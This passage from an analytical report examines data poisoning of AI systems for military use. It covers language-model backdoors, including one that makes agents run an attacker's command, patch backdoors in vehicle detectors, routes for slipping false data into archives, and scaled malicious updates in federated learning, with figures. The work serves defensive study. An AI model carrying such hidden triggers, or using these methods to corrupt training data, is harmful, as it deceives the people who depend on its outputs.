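To check the result further, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after three invented Latin-sounding words. At poisoning rates between 0.1 and 5 percent, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly on the rate. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the German backdoor with a success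 rate above 80 percent from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. How much each example could change the parameters mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers reduced that change, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

The experiment does not show that 250 web pages could make an analyst's chatbot give false information about troop movements. Producing gibberish is among the easiest behaviours to teach a model, and an analyst who received it would know at once that something was wrong. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker would need them to be collected and to survive filtering.

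Further training may also weaken the backdoors. Souly and colleagues trained the German-speaking models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30 percent, and similar training brought it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The test favoured the defenders because the people who wrote the corrective examples, though they did not use the trigger, knew that the unwanted behaviour involved German. Engineers at a defence ministry would not know what to correct.

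### Harder behaviours take more poison

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as agents that type commands into a computer, and tried to plant a backdoor that would make the agent download and run an attacker's program. With 250 poisoned documents, no model of any size did this.

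Poisoning 0.1 percent of the training text, about 500,000 documents, created a backdoor that made agents issue a malicious command. One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which can turn up in ordinary work. For 93 percent of requests with such a path, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. On a single attempt, it did so about half the time. A rare string of symbols worked as a trigger for only about 10 percent of requests in 32 attempts. The backdoor survived three further stages of clean training, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. Clean training had worked on the German backdoor, but it may have failed here because nothing in it contradicted the poisoned behaviour.

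In Hu and colleagues' results, the number of poisoned documents alone did not predict success. With the rare string, 50,000 poisoned documents gave a success rate of 0.6 percent in the smallest model, 21 percent in the middle one and 0.8 percent in the largest, in up to 32 attempts per request. Each figure comes from a single training run and the models read different amounts of clean text, so chance may explain much of the pattern. Even so, the results are much less regular than those of Souly and colleagues. When poisoned documents made up a fixed 0.1 percent of the text, larger models were clearly more vulnerable. The success rate with the file path was 13 percent in the smallest model, 52 percent in the middle one and 93 percent in the largest.

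For fine-tuning, the evidence for a fixed number of poisoned examples is stronger. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to make hidden calls to software tools. No attempt succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number needed may therefore be fairly constant for a given behaviour and training method, but it can be 50 for switching to German and 1,000 for misusing a tool.

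Clean data can even help the attacker. In *SilentCall*, training needed ordinary examples to keep the backdoor tied to its trigger. A model trained on too few of them misbehaves without the trigger, which makes the problem easy for engineers to catch. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), every training example was a list of numbers. One model wrote the lists for prompts from a user called Michael, and another wrote the lists for all other users. A model trained on the mixture answered Michael in German, although the lists contained no German. Training on the poisoned lists alone did not work, and even with twenty times as many of them, the model used German in at most 4 percent of answers. The model apparently needed the contrast between the two kinds of list to connect the behaviour with the name. An archive of machine-written reports could in principle contain a backdoor like this that no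 human reader would notice, but nobody has shown this with real reports.

### Poisoned pictures of military vehicles

TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, ran the most relevant test on military images. For *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) compiled MilCivVeh, a set of 1,456 public images with 2,438 vehicles labelled as civilian car, military truck or military tank. They trained two object detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10. A detector finds each object in an image, draws a box around it and names it, whereas a classifier gives one answer for the whole image.

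*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes four effects a small patch in a picture might have on a detector. The patch could make the detector report an object that is not there, change the class it assigns to the object beside the patch, change the class it assigns to every object in the picture, or make it miss an object. Liezenga and colleagues adapted and tested the attack that changes the class of every object. They blended a colourful square into the top left corner of some training images and relabelled all the vehicles in those images as military trucks. They tried nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels across.

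The table shows the lowest and highest results across the nine sizes. The F1 score is measured on clean test images and falls when a detector misses objects or gives wrong answers.

| Detector | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 94.9 |
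| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7 |

The attacker's best result was 52.2 percent, but the detector's F1 score fell from 94.2 to 71.5. Engineers who tested that detector on correctly labelled images would see that something was badly wrong. At a poisoning rate of 30 percent, Chan and colleagues had reached 76 percent on one public collection of everyday photographs and 49 percent on another. The size of the patch had no consistent effect on MilCivVeh, which is odd if the attack worked because of the patch.

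The patch may not have caused the errors. The detectors also called vehicles "truck" in clean images, often at a similar or higher rate than in the patched ones. The wrong labels alone might explain this. By the earlier formula for one-sided errors, if a detector ignores the patch and 40 percent of the other vehicles are labelled "truck", it will answer "truck" for anything with more than a 17 percent chance of being one. That would produce wrong answers on both patched and clean images. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the two causes. One way to separate them would be to train another detector on the same wrong labels without any patches and compare the results.

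Attack success rates for detectors can also mislead. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a detector can draw two boxes around one object, one with the attacker's class and one with the right class. Earlier studies counted this as a success. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the BadDet attack that changes the class of a nearby object, it succeeded more than 99 percent of the time by the usual count, but three different detectors still found between 45 and 76 percent of the marked objects under their true class. In those cases, an operator would have seen both "truck" and "tank" on the same vehicle, which is confusing but does not hide the true class.

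Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone cannot reliably put a strong backdoor into a detector, even at much higher poisoning rates. Attacks meant to hide objects from a detector worked on 29 to 98 percent of them, depending on the method and the detector. Their own attack succeeded more than 96 percent of the time on all three detectors, but it also alters the training loss function. To use it, an attacker would need to control the training computer or the company that runs it, and someone with that much access has less need for poisoned images.

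Other image experiments have needed less poison. *CIS-BA* (2025) used a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger for YOLOv3. The attack became reliable once about 0.9 percent of the images were poisoned, with no visible loss of performance on ordinary images, but this result comes from one test video. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested models that answer questions about pictures and found that triggers that did poorly at 1 percent poisoning all worked at about 5 percent. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three standard backdoors failed completely at 0.1 percent.

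### Finding the patches

Liezenga and colleagues also built AutoDetect, a tool that checks pictures for patches before the detector is trained. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder was trained on everyday photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and strange patterns badly. AutoDetect measures the rebuilding error in every small square of a picture and flags the picture if the largest error is unusually high. It does not use the labels or the detector, and on MilCivVeh it needed only 99 clean images to establish what errors are normal.

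The tool scored an AUROC of 0.941 on MilCivVeh, which means it gives a randomly chosen poisoned image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one 94 percent of the time. Half of the test images were poisoned, but in practice the share could be tiny. If a tool caught 95 percent of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean ones, it would flag 19 of the 20 poisoned images and 499 clean ones among the 10,000 images in the tank example. A person could check those 518 images in a day, so the tool would still be useful.

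Small patches are a bigger problem for AutoDetect. With its standard settings, it did hardly better than guessing on patches 10 or 15 pixels across in a large public collection. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that patches this small can poison a detector, but their results give little support for that, since the most successful attack on YOLOv10 at a 30 percent poisoning rate used the smallest patch, of 10 pixels. If the wrong labels rather than the patch caused that result, a tool that looks for patches would not have helped. AutoDetect also cannot be expected to find clean-label attacks that spread faint changes over a whole image. Such attacks have worked mainly on classifiers so far, but Liezenga and colleagues expect a much greater risk if someone transfers them to detectors.

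### Why the two studies disagree

Percentages exaggerate the gap between the language and vehicle experiments. The Dutch attack poisoned 20 percent of the MilCivVeh training images, which is at most 291 images because the training portion is smaller than the whole set. That is about the same number of examples as the 250 documents in the language attack. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, the 20 percent figure is high only because the data set is very small.

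This does not explain why the documents worked and the images mostly didn't. The detectors even trained on their images 30 times, while language models usually train on most of their text only once. No experiment has compared the two cases directly, so the following explanations are conjecture.

The detector had the harder task. The language model only had to produce random tokens after the trigger, and in every poisoned document those tokens came immediately after it. The detector had to connect a patch in the corner with the names of vehicles elsewhere in the picture, while still drawing correct boxes around them. Chan and colleagues give a similar reason for expecting detectors to be harder to backdoor than classifiers. Khan and Abusaqer's results fit this explanation, because 400 marked pictures were more than enough to backdoor simple classifiers when the trigger stayed in the same place.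 Hu and colleagues' results also fit, because 250 documents were not enough to teach the same kind of language model a more complicated behaviour.

The triggers also differ in how distinct they are. A text trigger is the same string of characters every time. The Dutch patch was partly transparent, so its colours changed with the background, and it covered between 0.1 and 2.4 percent of the picture. The detector could also learn from the poisoned images that tanks and cars are often called trucks, which was easier than learning the intended link to the patch. A language model learns nothing from random tokens after a rare trigger that would be useful elsewhere in ordinary text.

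Researchers could cheaply run a partial test of whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned images or on their share of the dataset. They would keep the 291 poisoned vehicle images and add 20,000 clean ones. If the number matters, the attack should work as well as before while the F1 score recovers. That would be a problem for armies, because their archives are much larger than MilCivVeh, and a few hundred poisoned images could be enough for an attack that is hard to notice. If the attack disappears, large archives are safer than small ones. The answer matters most for rare equipment. An archive of five million frames may still contain only 60 pictures of an unusual launcher, so an attacker who wants to hide it has to outweigh only those 60.

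### Triggers seen from satellites and by radar

A trigger has to be visible to the sensor. The best commercial satellite images show about 30 centimetres per pixel, so a metre-wide orange panel would be about three pixels across. A patch 25 pixels across, the size on which AutoDetect did well, would be 7.5 metres wide, about as long as a tank's hull. In drone video at two centimetres per pixel, the metre-wide panel would be 50 pixels across. One physical marker is therefore unlikely to work in both satellite and drone images. An arrangement of ordinary objects, like the person and the umbrella in *CIS-BA*, could be large enough to show up in satellite images, although that experiment used video from the ground.

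Liezenga and colleagues added all their patches digitally to both the training and test images. In the field, the trigger would be a muddy painted panel seen from an angle in poor light. Dunnett and colleagues cite earlier work on traffic signs in which backdoors trained with digital triggers worked less well when researchers used physical triggers. An army also cannot easily test its markers on the enemy's software.

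People are less likely to notice a trigger in synthetic aperture radar images, which are hard for humans to read. Analysts therefore depend more on software, and a few extra bright spots do not stand out. The obvious tool is a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that send a radar beam straight back to its source. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (*SAIPAS*, 2025) calculated where to place such reflectors on and around a tank so that recognition software misidentifies it. In simulation, four reflectors fooled one widely used network 69 percent of the time, even though the attacker did not know the radar's viewing angle.

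This is evasion, since the network had learned from clean data. A backdoor could make the attacker's task easier. The attacker would poison the training images so that one convenient arrangement of reflectors becomes the trigger, rather than search the finished network for a weakness. But a reflector's brightness changes with the viewing angle, so the poisoned images would have to cover many angles, and the attacker would probably need more of them. Public collections of radar images are small because the images are expensive to make and often secret, so a few dozen extra examples would be a large share of the data.

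Lemeire and colleagues found no published test of a reflector attack in which an aircraft or satellite imaged physical reflectors and the recognition software then failed. Every result on these attacks, including their own, came from simulation. The results may depend on the choice of simulator, as in the earlier experiments with simulated radar images. An attacker who relied on a poor simulator would discover its flaws only when the enemy's radar passed overhead.

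## How an enemy could get false data into a military system

An enemy who wants to poison an army's data has to get false examples past the people who collect, select and label them.

| Route | What the enemy needs | Check that has to fail | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public image collections | Control of web pages that a collection links to | Comparing downloads with the original files | As long as engineers train on that copy |
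| Ready-made models | An account on a model-sharing site | Confirming who made the file | Sometimes through all later training |
| Web text | A website or a Wikipedia account | The developer's filters | Until a new model trains on cleaner text |
| Retrieval stores | A page or document that the search will find | The model's or reader's judgement of the source | Until somebody removes the document |
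| Labelling | An annotator or other insider | A second opinion on the label | Until somebody relabels the images |
| Partners and captured equipment | Control of files that the army will collect | An intelligence officer's doubts | Until somebody traces and removes the files |
| The filmed scene | Decoys, paint or a radio transmitter | Correcting the label before training | As long as the wrong labels stay in the archive |

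### Public image collections and ready-made models

Many large public image collections are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each team downloads the pictures itself. If the owner of a web domain lets it lapse, anyone can buy it and put other pictures at the old addresses. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a finding by Carlini and colleagues that a buyer of expired domains could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. That is about 40,000 images in the first or 70,000 in the second, judging by the collections' names. Hershkovitz puts the cost at about 60 dollars.

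Carlini and colleagues measured this opportunity in 2023 but did not use it to poison anyone's model. A purchase would have affected only teams that downloaded the pictures afterwards. The researchers recommended that maintainers publish a checksum for each picture, a short code that changes if the file does, so that downloaders can reject swapped files, but this also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized. LAION, the non-profit behind the first collection, took its collections offline in December 2023 for a different reason, after Stanford researchers found links to child abuse images in them. It released a cleaned version of its largest collection in August 2024, but neither step changes the copies that teams already hold.

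A defence ministry would mainly use such a collection to give a model general visual skills before training it on military images. Checking the collection by eye first would offer little protection. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86 percent of poisoned images that had correct labels. The attack is more likely to fail during the later military training, because it has to affect a task whose training images the attacker has never seen.

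Engineers can also download a finished model. Hershkovitz describes fake models uploaded to model-sharing sites under names almost identical to those of trusted models. The primer presents one of them, PoisonGPT, as a case of poisoned training data, but the security company that built it as a demonstration edited the model's parameters directly. Checking the file against the developer's published checksum exposes this kind of fake. If nobody checks, later training may not remove a backdoor hidden in the model. Training on clean examples nearly erased the German-language backdoor described earlier, but the backdoor that made agents run malicious commands survived.

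### Web text and state media

The commercial chatbots on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal learn partly from public text, as ExecutiveGov points out, so an enemy can try to feed them false data by posting it on the open web.

Wikipedia releases complete copies of itself on a predictable schedule. A false sentence added just before a release stays in that copy even if an editor deletes it from the site an hour later. Hershkovitz reports an estimate that attackers could poison at least 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's documents this way.

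That figure describes an opportunity, but organised editing has also had a measured effect on model behaviour. *Small edits, large models* (2026) examined Wikipedia editing by animal welfare advocates. Three methods of connecting a model's behaviour with its training data all found that the editing affected behaviour on that subject, and found no effect on unrelated ones. Such a narrow effect would suit an enemy who wants a chatbot to repeat a false claim about a particular air base, because general tests would not reveal it.

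The strongest evidence that governments influence models through training data comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026). They searched CulturaX, a public text collection, and found 3.1 million documents that matched Chinese state-coordinated media. These made up 1.64 percent of the Chinese text, but as much as 24 percent of the documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. They then trained an existing model, Llama-2-13b, on more of this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. Commercial models also completed distinctive state-media phrases 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as phrases from general web text, which suggests that their training data included state media.

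Chinese editors wrote most of these articles to influence people rather than models, so this is not data poisoning in the strict sense, but a model can still absorb the slant. The problem is greatest in languages with few independent publishers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media makes up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur. An intelligence service that relies on a chatbot to interpret Uyghur text will probably get some of that slant in the answers.

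There is also evidence of intent to influence AI systems. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises leaked plans that Bloomberg obtained from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under American, British and EU sanctions. They include Wikipedia clones, reference sites built for AI developers to scrape, more than 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. The plans do not show that any of this worked, and contractors have a reason to promise their clients more than they can deliver.

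Lautman's other example is weaker. Three chatbots coloured Crimea as Russian on maps, apparently because Natural Earth, a widely used public map data set, shows it that way. Natural Earth's stated policy is to draw borders according to who controls the territory, so this may be the mapmakers' choice rather than Russian tampering.

### The Pravda network

Researchers have studied the Pravda network more than any other suspected attempt to influence chatbots. Pravda, Russian for "truth", consists of several hundred websites that republish Russian news, social media posts and Telegram messages. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* links it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. According to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit for the ratings company NewsGuard, the sites published 3.6 million articles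 in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day.

Output has since fallen on at least one site. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* cites an analysis by the German broadcaster NDR, which counted more than 800,000 articles on the German site over three years. That averages about 730 a day, but in June 2026 the site published only about 100. Four-fifths of its sources were Telegram channels.

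Few people read these articles, which is one reason to think they are aimed at software. Sadeghi and Blachez report that John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there that spreading Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI".

The material has reached places where developers get text. Hershkovitz cites a count of more than 1,900 links to the network in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, about four-fifths of them in the Russian and Ukrainian editions. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), also found links in the notes that users attach to posts on X. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reported Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and signs that developers had trained models on them.

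Developers can filter the archive, however. The developers of the European model TildeOpen removed Pravda's domains, along with others under EU sanctions, and also filtered Russian text by topic (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). Filtering by domain works against known sites, but it doesn't remove the same Telegram post when an unlisted blog has copied it.

Measurements of how often chatbots repeat such claims vary widely. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each from two countries. In the summer of 2026, InternetUA reported that the British think tank Demos had studied claims from another Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test, conducted with NewsGuard, of claims spread by Russia, China and Iran.

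| Audit | Published | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | March 2025 | 450 | 33% repeated the false claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | October 2025 | 416 | 5% supported it |
| Demos, via InternetUA | July 2026 | 3,000 | About 17% supported or strengthened it |
| NPR | August 2026 | 180 | About 25% failed to debunk it clearly |

These figures do not show a trend, because the questions differed. Sadeghi and Blachez asked each question in an innocent, a leading and a malign form, according to United24 Media. Alyukov and colleagues criticise the audit for not publishing its full set of questions and for wording some of them to get around safety filters. But their own study is small, and five of its 13 questions came from NewsGuard. NPR counted a muddled answer as a failure even if it included a useful warning further down.

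### Poisoned training or missing sources

A chatbot can repeat a false claim because it was trained on the claim or because it has just found it through a web search. The NewsGuard audit's summary says that the network infiltrates the data chatbots retrieve. The audit does not support Hershkovitz's stronger claim that the network "successfully poisons AI training data".

Alyukov and colleagues favour a different explanation, data voids. These are subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search turns up whatever else exists. Only 34 of their 416 answers cited a Pravda site, nearly all in response to narrow questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. Four of the 34 used the link to support the false claim. The researchers argue that if the network had poisoned the models' training, citations would have appeared across all kinds of question.

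Poisoned training would also have most effect on obscure subjects, which weakens this argument. If Pravda published 50 articles about an event, the false version would make up 0.5 percent of the coverage if honest outlets had published 10,000 articles, but 96 percent if they had published two. A model that reproduces the balance of its training text would give the false version only in the second case, just as a search engine would.

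The study's other results also do not rule out training as a source of the false claims. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, about 14 came from Google's Gemini, but nearly all the Pravda citations came from Microsoft's Copilot. So links to Pravda do not explain most of the errors. Gemini may have learned the claims in training, found them elsewhere or agreed with a misleading question.

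The date of a claim is better evidence of where a chatbot's error came from. In mid-July 2026, NPR tested chatbots on claims that had first appeared since December 2025, including one about a monastery that Russia had shelled in June. The models are unlikely to have trained on stories that recent, so most failures probably came from searches or from accepting the question's premise. NPR also found that Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. For older claims, researchers could ask each question twice, with web search on and off. If a chatbot still repeats a false claim with search off, the claim must come from the model itself, although it may have reached the training data through a newspaper rather than Pravda.

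Missing sources and deliberate manipulation can also occur together. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids to influence chatbots. The Russian affairs site Riddle argues that, because of this possibility, the data-void findings do not contradict NewsGuard's. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void on purpose.

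They also write that ordinary users are unlikely to see these falsehoods, which appear only in response to very specific questions on poorly covered subjects. Military analysts ask such questions all the time. No newspaper covers the fuel depot outside a small town or the commander of a particular battalion, so an enemy's one plausible web page may be the only page on the subject. Retrieval is therefore the most practical way to deceive an analyst through the web, and the evidence for it holds however the dispute about training is settled. As described earlier, poisoned retrieval is also easier to undo than poisoned training.

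### Annotators and insiders

Labelling takes hundreds of people, and hostile ones can go unnoticed. Hershkovitz cites research that rated 25 to 35 percent of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, as suspicious or unreliable. Hershkovitz infers from this that 3 to 5 percent of annotators could significantly change a model if they worked together. Army contractors presumably vet their staff better than an open marketplace does, but an enemy could plausibly recruit a few people out of several hundred.

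The damage hostile annotators could do depends on who labels which images. If software assigns images at random and 5 percent of annotators are hostile, they can mislabel about 5 percent of the tanks under nets. By the earlier arithmetic, the model still outputs "tank", at 95 percent. If three annotators vote on each image, the hostile ones would have a majority on only 0.7 percent of images. But if annotators may choose their own images, or if one small team handles all the night footage, the same few people could supply most of the labels for one group of images.

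Planting a backdoor through labels alone is even harder. If enemy tanks really carry orange panels, honest annotators will label 95 percent of them as tanks, and the model will learn to ignore the panels. To prevent this, the hostile annotators would have to paste panels into the images assigned to them, which requires permission to edit files.

An insider with that permission has the best access of any attacker. Hershkovitz distinguishes employees with a grievance, who tend to do conspicuous damage, from those recruited by a foreign service, who plant faults meant to last. The primer also counts AI agents as insiders, because an enemy who took control of an agent that gathers data for an organisation could use it to quietly alter or leave out records. The most useful protection is a log that records every change and that the person making the change cannot edit.

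### Partners and captured equipment

A partner can unknowingly pass on false images if an enemy has already tampered with its archive. The receiving army usually has less information about where a partner's images came from than it has for its own data. When partners train a shared model, a hostile member can send harmful model updates without revealing any images.

The enemy has more control over data taken from its captured equipment. A captured drone may hold video, maps and radio recordings, which are valuable training data because they show the war from the enemy's side. The enemy can also put doctored files on a drone and let it come down on purpose. Deception planners have long done this with paper documents, most famously in 1943, when British intelligence put false invasion plans on a corpse for the Germans to find.

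Intelligence officers know to distrust a lucky find, and they can compare the files with other sources. An engineer who is short of enemy footage may be less suspicious. The attack also depends on chance, since the right unit has to find the drone and somebody has to send its contents to a training team. An enemy that captures a drone with a recognition model running on board also gets a copy of the model to experiment with.

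### When a decoy teaches the next model

Placing something in front of the camera requires less access than any other route. Hershkovitz cites an experiment in which stickers on a stop sign made software read it as a speed limit sign. That was evasion, like the painted tank described earlier. If an annotator later labels a frame of that tank correctly, the next model learns that tanks can have that pattern.

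A decoy affects later models only if the army keeps the recording, leaves the wrong label on it and trains on enough such recordings. Suppose the camera can pick up some difference between real tanks and the forty inflatable ones in the earlier example. If the army strikes ten, sees them collapse and corrects the labels on the earlier frames, the other thirty stay in the archive as tanks, and the next model gives similar inflatables a 75 percent probability of being tanks. If the army strikes thirty and corrects those labels, that probability falls to 25 percent and the model has learned to recognise the decoy.

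An enemy cannot easily use the same decoys both to waste missiles and to corrupt training data. A missile strike reveals that a decoy is fake, so the best decoys for corrupting training data are those that drones film and nobody attacks. Most armies would probably prefer to make their opponent waste an expensive missile, because that gain is immediate and certain.

An enemy can exploit a model even when its training data is labelled correctly. If the model has learned to classify vehicles with visible seams as inflatable decoys, a crew could attach false seams to a real tank so that the model dismisses it.

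### False positions at sea and in the air

Most large civilian ships broadcast their identity, type and position through a radio system called AIS. The system does not check whether a broadcast is true. Engineers can label satellite images of ships by matching each ship with the broadcast from the same place and time, which is much cheaper than paying annotators.

If images are labelled by matching them to ships' broadcasts, an enemy can control how its own ships are labelled. If a naval supply ship broadcasts that it is a fishing boat, the matched image enters the training set as a fishing boat. Comparing the size in the image with the type in the broadcast would catch a 150-metre ship claiming to be a fishing boat, but not a spy ship built on a trawler's hull. A false broadcast that places a ship in an empty patch of sea does less harm to an image model, because there is no ship in the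 image to label.

Ghost signals matter more to software that learns normal patterns of movement and flags anything unusual. Hershkovitz warns that poisoned training data could blind such software when it monitors ADS-B, the aircraft equivalent of AIS. A 2022 essay for the U.S. Naval Institute mentions one method, the "boiling frog" attack, in which the attacker changes the data so gradually that the model comes to treat each change as normal.

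Suppose software flags any patrol flight more than 30 kilometres from the average route of the past twelve months. If the enemy moves its route by 4 kilometres a month, the distance from that moving average never exceeds 26 kilometres. After a year the patrol is 48 kilometres from where it began, and the software has raised no alarm. Comparing each flight with a fixed older record as well would reveal the shift, but it would also cause more false alarms when routes change for ordinary reasons.

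### Whether an attacker could rely on it

Hershkovitz's primer calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and advises those who run military systems to assume that some will occur. Its central argument is that poisoning data takes less effort than defending against it. An enemy may be able to influence a classified model without breaking into a classified network, by corrupting a public source that many developers use. The defender has to check everything, because the attacker needs only one source to get through.

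But several things must go right for one false source to work. Say a crawler must collect a false page, the developer's filters must keep it, training on it must change the model, the army must choose that model, and the army must still be using it when the attacker needs the fault. If each step has an even chance, the attack works 3 percent of the time. Ten independent attempts would raise the chance that at least one works to 27 percent, which supports Hershkovitz's point about cost but is still a poor basis for planning an offensive.

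An attacker would also find it hard to time the false data, because few outsiders know when an army retrains its models, whereas anyone can look up when Wikipedia makes its next copy. The Pentagon's move away from Claude, described earlier, shows that a military can also drop a model for reasons unrelated to its data. False text on the open web may still reach the replacement, since competing suppliers use many of the same pages.

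Attackers also need to know whether they have succeeded. They can test a public chatbot by asking it questions. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes planting pages that contain invented names or facts, so that researchers can see whether a chatbot's answer used them. An enemy can't query a target recognition model on a closed network, so it could only watch what happens to its own vehicles. Suppose an army normally strikes 30 percent of exposed tanks, and the enemy sends out ten tanks with orange panels. If the panels had no effect, all ten would survive less than 3 percent of the time. But the test puts ten crews at risk, and it gives the army footage of the panels that honest annotators may label correctly.

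The primer itself acknowledges much of this, noting that an attack with a 95 percent success rate in the laboratory can still fail in practice if it does not survive model updates or affect real decisions. These objections apply more to an enemy who needs a particular model to fail on a particular day than to one who only wants to lower the quality of an opponent's intelligence or make officers doubt software that works.

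### Confirmed cases

None of the four main cases in Hershkovitz's primer involves a military training set. Tay was a public chatbot. The work on Wikipedia and LAION measured what attackers could do, and the study of software that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin was a controlled experiment. Pravda is a real operation, but its effect on training is disputed. The Naval Institute essay says real-world examples of poisoning are plentiful, but the ones it gives, such as software that mistook a turtle for a rifle, are evasion attacks.

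Neither work reports a military case, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. An army that found poisoned data would probably classify the discovery, and an attacker would want to keep the method secret in order to use it again. An army might also mistake an attack for ordinary labelling errors. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that somebody has succeeded, and that one success in ten would become public. Hearing of none would lower that chance only to about 18 percent.

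## Training on separate data sets without pooling them

Allies that are not allowed to exchange their images can still train a model together. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the updated parameters to a central server, which combines them. A sealed platform keeps the data in one protected place, and outside developers can bring their models in but cannot take the data out. With either method, the people who build the model may never see the examples it learned from.

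### One round of federated learning

Suppose Norway, Poland and Britain hold 2,000, 5,000 and 3,000 images of vehicles. A server sends each of them the current model, with parameters $\theta_t$. Each country trains it for a while on its own images and returns its own version, $\theta_k$. The server then averages the versions, weighting each by the number of images $n_k$ behind it:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k\qquad\text{where}\quad n=\sum_k n_k$$

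This rule is called federated averaging. Say one parameter starts at 0.40. Norway's snow images move it to 0.70, Poland's move it to 0.50, and Britain's leave it at 0.40. The new value is the weighted average, $0.2\times0.70+0.5\times0.50+0.3\times0.40=0.51$. The server then sends out the new model for the next round. For a model with 10 million parameters of four bytes each, an update takes 40 megabytes, about as much as a minute of compressed drone video.

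The countries still have to agree on labels in advance. If Norwegian annotators label burnt-out tanks as tanks and Polish annotators label them as wreckage, training pulls the same parameters in opposite directions, and neither country can look at the other's images to find out why. The server also has to rely on the image counts each country reports. If Britain reported 93,000 images instead of 3,000, its version of the model would get 93 percent of the weight.

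Researchers have also reconstructed recognisable training pictures from updates computed on small batches of images. Engineers can prevent this with secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server read only the sum of the updates, but the server then can't detect when an individual update is abnormal.

### How one participant can corrupt the shared model

A hostile participant could mislabel its own images, but among ten equal sites it supplies only a tenth of the data. It can do more by altering the update itself. Suppose the model has nearly settled, so the nine honest sites return it almost unchanged, and the attacker wants the parameters to be $X$. It sends

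$$\theta_t+10\,(X-\theta_t)$$

and the average of all ten versions comes out at $X$.

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues divided a public collection of small photographs unevenly among 100 simulated participants. The attacker tried to make the shared model classify cars with certain features, such as racing stripes, as birds. A single malicious participant, chosen for one training round, could make this backdoor work every time immediately afterwards.

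An update ten times the normal size is easy to spot if the server can read it, but a smaller one is harder to judge because the server has no images to compare it with. An honest site with unusual data also sends an unusual update. Allies train together partly because their data differ, so they should expect unusual updates.

### The median and the Arctic unit

If ten equally weighted sites each send an update for one parameter, and nine send 1 while an attacker sends 100, the average is 10.9. This moves the parameter almost eleven times as far as the honest updates alone would. The median, the middle value when the updates are sorted, stays at 1.

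The same problem can be worked through with an honest Arctic unit in place of the attacker. If the unit has the only snow images and the correct update for snow is 5, the median is still 1, as it would be without the unit. The plain average is 1.4, which is at least closer to the correct value.

Several rules for combining updates are less sensitive to extreme updates than averaging is. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Norm clipping shrinks any update above a set size. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, keeps only the update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours.

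| Rule | Nine send 1, one sends 100 | Nine send 1, one sends 5 | Four send 1, six send 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10.9 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 5 |
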